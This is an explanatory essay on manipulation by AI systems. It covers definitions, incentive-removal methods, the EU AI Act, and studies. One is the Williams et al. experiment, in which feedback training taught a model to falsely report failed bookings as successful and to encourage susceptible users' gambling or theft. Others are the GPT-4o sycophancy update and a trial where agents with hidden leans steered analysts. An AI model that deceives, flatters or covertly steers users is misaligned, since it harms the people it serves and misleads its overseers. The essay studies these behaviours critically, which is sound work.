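In another, less successful trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have led GPT-4 to recognise what the instructions were for, or to give more weight to avoiding harm. It is hard to tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed without also changing how it interprets the request.

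The test can also distinguish what a system intends from why it learned its behaviour. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level. By this test it did not intend to get the coin, even though it had learned to run right because it was rewarded for getting coins. Similarly, an assistant could learn to flatter people because flattery earned high ratings, and keep flattering them when nobody was rating it.

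### Leaving intent out

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid these difficulties by defining manipulation without intent. On their definition, a language system's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message

- bypassed his rational deliberation,
- gave him a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion, or
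- put him under pressure by making him face a cost from the system if he refused.

"Benefits the system" can mean a higher reward, which developers can often check because they wrote the objective. This condition is meant to separate manipulation that training encourages from error. A false statement that earns the system no reward is a mistake and probably needs a different remedy.

Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition of manipulation includes graphic warnings about smoking, sad stories, and jokes that rely on a moment of false belief. It also includes threats, which Carroll and colleagues would call coercion. Kenton and colleagues accept this breadth because they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits the person.

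Carroll and colleagues object that a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent also includes accidents. During training, systems often try actions at random to find out what works. If one of these actions happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded, it would count as manipulation even if the system never repeated it. They also doubt that the objective alone is enough to identify a benefit, since a model may have learned manipulative behaviour from its training data.

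Kenton and colleagues' definition is more useful to a developer monitoring a system, who needs something measurable and can tolerate false alarms. Intent matters more for predicting what a system will do when someone blocks one of its methods, because a system that intends a result should look for another way to get it.

### Removing the incentive

If the incentive comes from a path through the user's opinions, a designer can try to remove that path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than the clicks it actually gets. In the simulation, the predicted chance that the strong-left user clicks a left-wing article would stay at 40%. Showing her seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would yield 9.9 predicted clicks, fewer than the 12 from left-wing articles alone, so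 polarising her would no longer increase the reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt take a similar approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They use the term "delicate state" for the parts of a person, such as beliefs or moods, that a system should have no incentive to change. The designer specifies how the delicate state would naturally develop, and the system learns as though its actions had no effect on that state.

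The designer must therefore decide what is delicate. A maths tutor has to change some of its students' beliefs, which cannot be fully separated from the rest of their minds. Predictions also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own. A recommender that relies on her old preferences will keep showing her little political news, but if it updates them from her behaviour, it can again gain by changing them. Finally, removing an incentive does not remove the influence. A recommender that gains nothing from making people angry may still make them angry as a side effect of showing them what they are likely to click.

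A penalty deals with side effects more directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues estimate how users' preferences would have changed without the recommender and penalise it for departing from that. Roughly, the recommender maximises

engagement − λ × (distance between the user's preferences and where they would have been anyway),

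where λ sets how much the departure costs.

The penalty requires an estimate of how people would have changed without the recommender, which nobody can observe, and "without the recommender" is itself ambiguous. Even a perfect estimate would not show which changes are good. As Carroll and colleagues point out, some people would have become more polarised anyway. The penalty would discourage the recommender from moderating their views. It would also penalise a system for teaching someone a new interest at their request.

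### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, which makes them an attractive source of reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on such ratings might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

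Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model's tool for booking tickets always failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to it about problems such as drinking or gambling, and some rated it highly for encouragement. A simulated pharmacist asked whether she should sell medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

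Most real users would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from notes about their character, such as a tendency to follow advice without question. It also learned to tell them apart when the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue.

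A short calculation with invented ratings shows why so few users are enough.

| | Encouragement | Honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible user | 9 | 5 |
| Other user | 2 | 7 |

If 2% of users are susceptible, honest advice for everyone earns an average of 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96, and encouragement for everyone earns 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users earns 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04, the highest of the three. As long as the model can tell which users are susceptible, it loses no reward on the other 98%. A developer who watched only the average rating would see a small improvement, from 6.96 to 7.04.

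Mistakes change the result. In one version of the experiment, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. With the ratings above, each correct guess gains 4 points and each wrong one loses 5. If a share q of users is susceptible, the average gain over honesty is

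0.75 × 4 × q − 0.20 × 5 × (1 − q) = 4q − 1.

The model gains on average only if more than a quarter of users are susceptible. At 2%, it would lose 0.92 points per conversation, so training would push it to be honest or to get better at telling users apart. An assistant that remembers its users can tell them apart more easily. Paid raters are usually harder to target, because the model knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

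### Countermeasures that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. These tests were also poor at detecting the behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

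They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The training process produced this change, and the model need not have had any plan, even though one would expect a system with intent to try another method when its first was blocked.

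The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they intended to manipulate users. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while showing a willingness to deceive them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

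The experiments have limits. The users were simulated, the booking tool failed every time, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm much. However, the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human approval can teach models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

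A less extreme version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

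OpenAI had made several other changes in the same update and believed that they might have contributed in combination, so the case does not isolate the effect of training on approval. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it went with the users' ratings.

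## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion

OpenAI apparently didn't intend to mislead anyone with the update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. Whether the updated model manipulated them depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers still disagree about that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in 2026, introduces the problem with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. Giving her reasons hasn't worked, and he isn't willing to force her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulative. A definition of manipulation should explain what they have in common without also condemning the ordinary ways in which teachers, doctors and friends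 influence people.

### Getting around reason

Recent tests of language models treat manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. This fits the popular image of subliminal advertising, in which a cinema shows the words "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience goes out to buy some. Such messages probably have little effect, but if they worked, they would clearly be manipulative.

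Taken literally, this definition excludes everything on Irving's list. When he nags Tonya, for example, she notices, thinks about it and gives in. A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, which covers Irving's tactics but also much that seems innocent. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make a good impression, even though her clothes are poor evidence of how she works. A parent who asks a child how he would feel if someone took his toys is also appealing to feeling.

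One could reply that feelings are often part of reasoning, as when the child's discomfort helps him see why taking toys is wrong. But then we need a way to identify which appeals to feeling are legitimate, and the definition was supposed to provide it.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo treats manipulation as hostile to reason without requiring that it bypass reasoning. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The manipulator needs the victim's reasoning to work, because the plan depends on the conclusions the victim will draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts like this must specify which reasons count, because a person's evidence may favour one choice, the facts another and morality a third.

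### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They focus on online influence that exploits weak points in how people make decisions. For example, an online shop might learn that a customer buys on impulse when he is tired, and save its offers for late at night. He sees the offers but doesn't know why they appear at that hour.

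Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A teenager can manipulate his parents by nagging them for a new phone, even though they know exactly what he is doing and why. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as obvious. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intentions must be hidden, or at least deniable. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but not the teenager.

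Influence does not seem to be manipulative just because it is hidden. A surgeon's calm voice may steady a patient who never notices its effect, but few people would call this manipulation.

The business ethicist Alan Strudler describes a narrower kind of hidden influence, which works only because the target doesn't know how it works. The surgeon's voice doesn't count if it would still calm a patient who knew why she was using it. This resembles the test of whether influence would still work if the target understood it. Strudler offers his criterion as a sufficient condition for manipulation, not a complete definition, so the nagging teenager is not a counterexample.

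### Trickery and mistakes

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. On this account, deception is manipulation of beliefs. Iago is a good example of a manipulator, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy.

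Defenders of this approach disagree about whose standards count. Suppose a salesman tells a customer that a laptop's battery is excellent. He thinks he is lying, but the claim is true. By his own standards he tried to give her a faulty belief, but by an objective standard he didn't. A sincere conspiracy theorist who terrifies his neighbours is the reverse case. Noggle's 1996 definition uses the influencer's standards, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers it the most significant influencer-focused account. An objective standard is easier to apply to a language model, because it doesn't require establishing what the model considers true.

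Nagging is also a problem for this view. Suppose a father thinks his son is too young for a phone but buys him one after the fortieth request. He may correctly believe that he will get no peace otherwise, so he has no obviously faulty belief or emotion. *Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) therefore widens the theory to what it calls the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Pressure qualifies when it makes people act against their own better judgement (akrasia), as the father does when he buys the phone.

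Manipulative pressure may not always work by causing a mistake. Another father might correctly judge that a quiet month is worth the price of a phone. He would have made no mistake, even though his son used the same tactic. Noggle could reply that the two have struck a bargain, though many parents would still feel manipulated.

### Pressure short of coercion

Other philosophers start from cases that the trickery account explains poorly. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he should take it, but he agrees to stay on good terms with her. He could refuse, though it would be awkward. On this view, manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than anyone could reasonably be expected to resist.

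Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him, so not all manipulation works by pressure. Pressure can also be innocent, as when a friend makes it harder for you to miss her wedding by honestly saying that she will be sad if you do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people who write about manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

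A natural definition of manipulation is influence by either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow similarly defined it in 1978 as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such a definition covers most of Irving's tactics but doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

One of Rudinow's examples is harder to classify. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man tricked the officer. He seems to have manipulated the psychiatrist too, but without changing her beliefs or feelings about him. He used the rules against her, much as a voter does when he misreports his preferences.

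### Indifference to reasons

On Michael Klenk's (2022) account, manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude. Someone manipulates when he uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the target to do, think or feel what he wants. An advertiser does this if she tries a thousand slogans and keeps the one that sells most, without caring whether it is informative or misleading. The account also explains why trickery and nagging both count as manipulation, since a teenager who nags doesn't care that his fortieth request contains no new reason.

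Marcia Baron had earlier described manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence other people. But someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop also tries too hard, and he is annoying rather than manipulative. Klenk's account avoids this problem because sound arguments reveal reasons. But it faces a different one, because people often innocently don't care whether their influence reveals reasons. Someone who dresses up for a first date may not care whether his jacket gives his date a reason to like him, and a mother who sings her baby to sleep isn't offering reasons at all.

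### Doing without an exact definition

Every account so far has a plausible counterexample, and some philosophers conclude that no strict definition exists. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, including exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The more of these features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the closer it comes to a clear case of operating a person like a machine. This account fits the way people use the word, but it gives no firm answer for influences that have only some of the features or have them only moderately.

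Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges with Richard Thaler, doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his 2025 work. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, which requires only an approximate definition that picks out the forms a government should regulate. He also discusses "sludge", which means deliberately making something harder to do than it needs to be. If a company lets people subscribe with one click but makes them telephone to cancel, a legislator can prohibit this without settling everyday cases, such as whether teenagers manipulate their parents.

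But such a definition is little help in understanding the cases the law should leave alone, such as a friend's guilt trip. Legislators also need some idea of what makes an influence bad before they choose which kinds to prohibit.

### The argument from autonomy

A common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. Many medical ethicists hold for this reason that a patient's consent is invalid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. Spelled out, the argument runs:

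1. A person chooses autonomously only if she decides by her own assessment of the reasons.
2. Manipulation interferes with that assessment.
3. Interfering with someone's autonomous choice is wrong unless something outweighs it.
4. Therefore, manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs it.

People rarely choose the way premise 1 describes. They fall in love, take up the cello and forgive each other without adding up reasons, and these choices are as much their own as any others. A defender of the premise can reply that assessing reasons need not be cold or deliberate, since affection can be a good response to what someone is like. On this reading, the premise requires only that a person's beliefs and feelings respond to her situation, and that she could reconsider if she wanted to.

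Sarah Buss objects to premise 2. She argues that manipulators leave the choice to their targets and usually rely on them to make it. Iago's plan would fail if Othello couldn't draw conclusions and act on them. The reply is that people also need accurate information to achieve the ends they have chosen. Othello doesn't want to kill a faithful wife, but his false belief leads him to do so. This reply works less well for pressure. The father who buys the phone knows all the facts, and if mild pressure undermines his autonomy, perhaps a tempting discount does too.

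Buss also gives a reason to doubt premise 3. She argues that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because some of it is harmless or even valuable. Courtship, for example, often involves a lot of manipulation. A defender can save the premise by limiting it to interference that a person would reject, on the grounds that influence she would accept on reflection doesn't wrong her.

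Manipulation can protect an autonomous choice. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a guilt trip to stop her. He seems to be supporting her decision, but honest persuasion would have been better. The autonomy argument can explain why. The guilt trip is regrettable because it interferes with her choice now, but justified because it leaves her more autonomous overall. Philosophers who think nobody may undermine a person's autonomy, even to increase it, will reject this explanation.

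The argument is therefore most convincing against trickery that the target would object to if they knew about it. Condemning open pressure on the same grounds requires a more demanding idea of autonomy.

### Harm and other explanations

Manipulation often leaves people worse off, but that can't be the only reason it is wrong. Suppose a shop's AI assistant lies to a customer to sell him an expensive laptop, and the laptop happens to suit him perfectly. He suffers no outcome harm, which is harm from what a person ends up believing or doing. Most people would still say the shop wronged him by the way it influenced him, which is called process harm. A developer who measured only whether users ended up worse off would miss process harm.

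Claudia Mills locates the process harm in how manipulators treat reasons, which interest them "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". They therefore treat a person as a device to operate. Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is not a distinct kind of wrong. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right, such as a customer's right not to be lied to about what he is buying. Her view explains the laptop case well, but it is harder to name the right that a nagging teenager infringes.

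### Always wrong, or wrong unless something outweighs it?

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who can find it only by manipulating her. It is hard to believe that he should let the bomb go off.

On one view, Irving's manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it still counts against what he does, even though the lives he saves count for more. On another, manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and the presumption fails here, so the lives saved have no wrong to outweigh. If Irving could also find the bomb by honest questioning, he would have a moral reason to prefer it only on the first view.

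Baron combines the two. Some manipulation isn't wrong at all, such as a feint in football, a bluff at poker, or a play that works on the audience's emotions. Cases like these cancel the presumption that manipulation is wrong. In other cases, manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs it. This seems the most plausible of the common positions, because it explains why Irving should try honest questioning first and why a poker player needn't.

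Cohen rejects even the presumption against manipulation, holding that it isn't typically bad. But he also counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as putting a nervous guest at ease. People who use the word only for influence they disapprove of could still agree with him about whether any particular act is bad.

### Can a machine without intentions manipulate?

A plan to lead someone astray, which a machine may be incapable of forming, seems too strict a requirement for manipulation even among people. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be their purpose, yet Joan doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. Small children can also behave manipulatively before they can form complicated plans.

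The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever make people do more of something, such as buying a product or staying on the site. It may settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One possible answer is that manipulation never requires intention. Another is that it always does, so the algorithm can't manipulate. Many people find both answers unattractive. Some philosophers instead hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like".

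On Klenk's account, machines can manipulate in the full sense, because the algorithm selects designs by their effect and doesn't check whether they give users reasons. On a related view, a system is manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from becoming so. By that standard, the case against OpenAI over the GPT-4o update is that the company added a reward for users' approval without testing specifically for flattery.

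Whether a system intended its influence matters less for preventing harm than for assigning blame. A user who overdraws his account because the system created false urgency loses the same money either way. But calling something manipulation usually implies that someone is responsible for it, and if the system isn't, the people who built or deployed it are the obvious candidates.

### Cigarette packets, organ donation and charm

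The accounts differ on whether three familiar kinds of influence are manipulative. In the first, a cigarette packet carries an accurate photograph of a diseased lung, and the smoker who sees it already knows the risks. In the second, a country registers every adult as an organ donor unless they opt out. In the third, a salesman charms a customer until she wants to please him by buying something.

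| Account | Cigarette packet | Organ donation | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-rational influence | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Only if people can't easily see how the default affects them | Only if she can't easily see what he is doing |
| Trickery or mistake | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | Only for people who fail to act on their own objections | Only if it distorts her judgement or makes her act against it |
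| Pressure | Arguably, if the disgust is a cost | Only if opting out is hard | Only if it makes refusing hard |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends on how officials chose the picture | Probably manipulation | Probably manipulation |

The photograph may make the smoker feel the danger as strongly as he should, so Noggle's theory allows it, provided the disease is a typical result of smoking and not a rare one chosen for its appearance. On Klenk's account, it matters whether officials wanted smokers to appreciate the danger or just picked whichever image made the most people quit. The same photograph could then be manipulative in one country but not in another because officials chose it for different reasons, which is odd if we care about what happens to the smoker.

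Opt-out donation is a nudge, and defenders of nudges often argue that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A surgeon must describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, or mention one before the other, and patients are more likely to agree if they hear about survival. Likewise, a state without an opt-out rule has some other default.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the inevitability of some default doesn't justify choosing one in order to exploit people's inertia. It gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival job candidate out of the door so that he misses his interview.

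The state can still defend its choice on other grounds. If most people want to donate but never fill in the form, an opt-out rule brings the register closer to what they want. The rule may wrong people who object to donating but never get round to saying so. On Noggle's account, it may lead them into a mistake, and the state can reduce their number by writing to everyone and making it easy to opt out. Hiding the form on an obscure website would be the kind of sludge that worries Sunstein, whatever one thinks of defaults in general.

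Charm is the hardest of the three to explain as trickery. If the customer knows that the laptop is nothing special and buys it to please a salesman she likes, she may have made no mistake. But she is mistaken if her liking for him makes her overrate the laptop, or if she is fooled by his pretending to like her. The second possibility arises constantly with chatbots, because their warmth suggests an affection they may not have.

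### An honest adviser with a hidden lean

All of these accounts allow an adviser to give good reasons, but the adviser may give them for only one side. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested this assumption.

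Fifty analysts each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for about an hour. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend whether to expand it or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't said how to measure productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four decisions that the analysts faced along the way:

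- whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how they changed over time;
- whether to cover all member farms or only those in the programme;
- whether to give every farm equal weight or to weight farms by production.

Each decision, including the final recommendation, had two defensible options. A coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which one the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions were to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other.

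Across four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side. People can also miss such influence when no AI is involved. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it while the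 estate agents largely denied it.

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Its lean towards a policy raised the chance that an analyst would recommend it by 17 percentage points, but this effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, each analytical decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted from the agent's assigned leans alone whether analysts would recommend expanding or ending the programme. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An agent could therefore strongly affect a conclusion without arguing for it directly.

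The trial was limited to a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The most important limitation is that they told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent might do less forcefully. Ordinary agents aren't neutral, though. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

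The trial also did not show that the agent made the analysts' work worse. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. This comparison is weak because the group without the agent was just 11 people who had chosen not to use it, according to 新智元's *现实版"思想钢印"！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Still, if the agent wronged the analysts, it was probably through process harm, meaning harm from how it influenced them rather than from the results.

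新智元 also quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who called the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation. The philosophical accounts only partly support that description.

The agent did not literally bypass the analysts' reason, because it offered arguments they could inspect and reject. But in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so some of them may have gone along with the agent without weighing its arguments.

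The **hidden influence** account comes closest to a clear verdict of manipulation, because the analysts could see the arguments but couldn't easily have discovered the lean. Strudler's narrower condition, that the influence worked only because the analysts were unaware of it, is harder to apply, since the trial had no group that knew about the lean.

**Trickery or mistake.** The agent had orders not to lie, and choosing a defensible option isn't a mistake. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. An analyst who concluded that only one option made sense had a false belief, and one who never considered the alternative had paid too little attention to something important. Under Noggle's theory, the agent's influence could count as manipulation if it worked through either error.

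**Pressure.** The agent imposed no cost on analysts who disagreed, so it didn't manipulate them in this sense.

**Indifference to reasons.** The agent had to argue honestly and give way to clear evidence, so its method revealed reasons. A coin flip decided which side it argued, regardless of the reasons, but both sides had good ones, so this probably isn't manipulation on Klenk's account.

On Sunstein's approach, whether the law should intervene would presumably depend on who biased the agent and why. There is little reason to regulate an experiment that assigns the bias by coin flip, but much more reason to regulate a software company that secretly instructs its agent to favour the company's own products.

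The accounts also imply different remedies. If the fault lies in hiding the lean, the agent need only disclose it. But disclosure would not help an analyst who still heard only one side, and nobody could disclose a lean that the developer hadn't noticed. The researchers suggest that agents make the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own.

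## How laws and company rules define manipulation

Legislators who ban manipulation and companies that train models not to manipulate have to choose a definition, though philosophers haven't agreed on one. Their definitions give different answers even in small cases. Suppose a shop's AI assistant falsely tells a customer that a €30 laptop sleeve goes off sale at midnight. He had meant to think about it until the weekend, but he buys it at once. The sleeve fits and is worth the price, and he is happy with it.

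### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of AI practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

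- someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
- this causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

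There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them that July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The February draft recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

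The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation in force. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and these bans have applied since 2 December. The ban on sexual images, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), depends on whether the person shown consented and doesn't mention significant harm, which often decides whether the ban on manipulation applies.

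### The technique

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too fast to notice. The guidelines also apply the term to influence that people perceive without realising how it works or how it affects their decisions.

The European Commission doesn't take "purposefully" to require that anyone intended to manipulate. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn higher ratings from people, and the ban can apply even if neither the developer nor the business using it wanted this. It could therefore cover the model that learned from simulated users' ratings to encourage gamblers. The Commission's guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm, but they give no method for telling incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. One way would be to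 check for a systematic pattern, as in Carroll and colleagues' test.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, so a technique can be deceptive even if nobody intended it to be. A chatbot that makes things up by mistake will usually escape the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The false deadline for the laptop sleeve is clearly a deceptive technique if the assistant uses it to make sales.

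Under the guidelines, the ban can cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

### The impaired decision

Under the guidelines, a person can make an informed decision only if he understands his options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting his behaviour. The customer who bought the sleeve didn't know that he could wait until the weekend, so he misunderstood his options. A lawyer for the shop could reply that the impairment must be substantial, and that a wrong belief about a deadline doesn't substantially impair anyone's judgement about a €30 purchase.

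The Commission takes its standard from EU consumer law, under which authorities consider how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. An authority only has to prove that the practice was capable of changing someone's decision, not that it did. Under the AI Act, the authority would normally consider an average member of the group that the system affects.

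This standard suits a misleading advertisement that everybody sees, but not a personalised system, because a model that misleads only the 2% of users who are susceptible may leave the average user unaffected. The guidelines therefore let authorities examine the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is closely tailored.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Examples in the guidelines include a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that aims predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this provision,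 since anyone can be lonely, but a companion chatbot that exploits it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

### Significant harm

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines list factors for judging whether it is significant, including how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The harm is clearly significant when a chatbot encourages self-harm, but normally not when a system causes a few bruises.

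The customer with the sleeve has suffered no such harm, so the AI Act doesn't prohibit the sale. It might not prohibit a million sales made the same way either, even though customers would have spent €30 million under a false impression. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

Other EU law fills much of this gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law against misleading sales methods, does not require significant harm. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes rushing buyers by falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time. A shop that does this has broken consumer law even if the customer is pleased. But the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers. It would not cover a chatbot that used the same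 trick to hurry someone into signing a political petition, and Article 5 probably wouldn't either unless significant harm was likely.

### What the drafters left undefined

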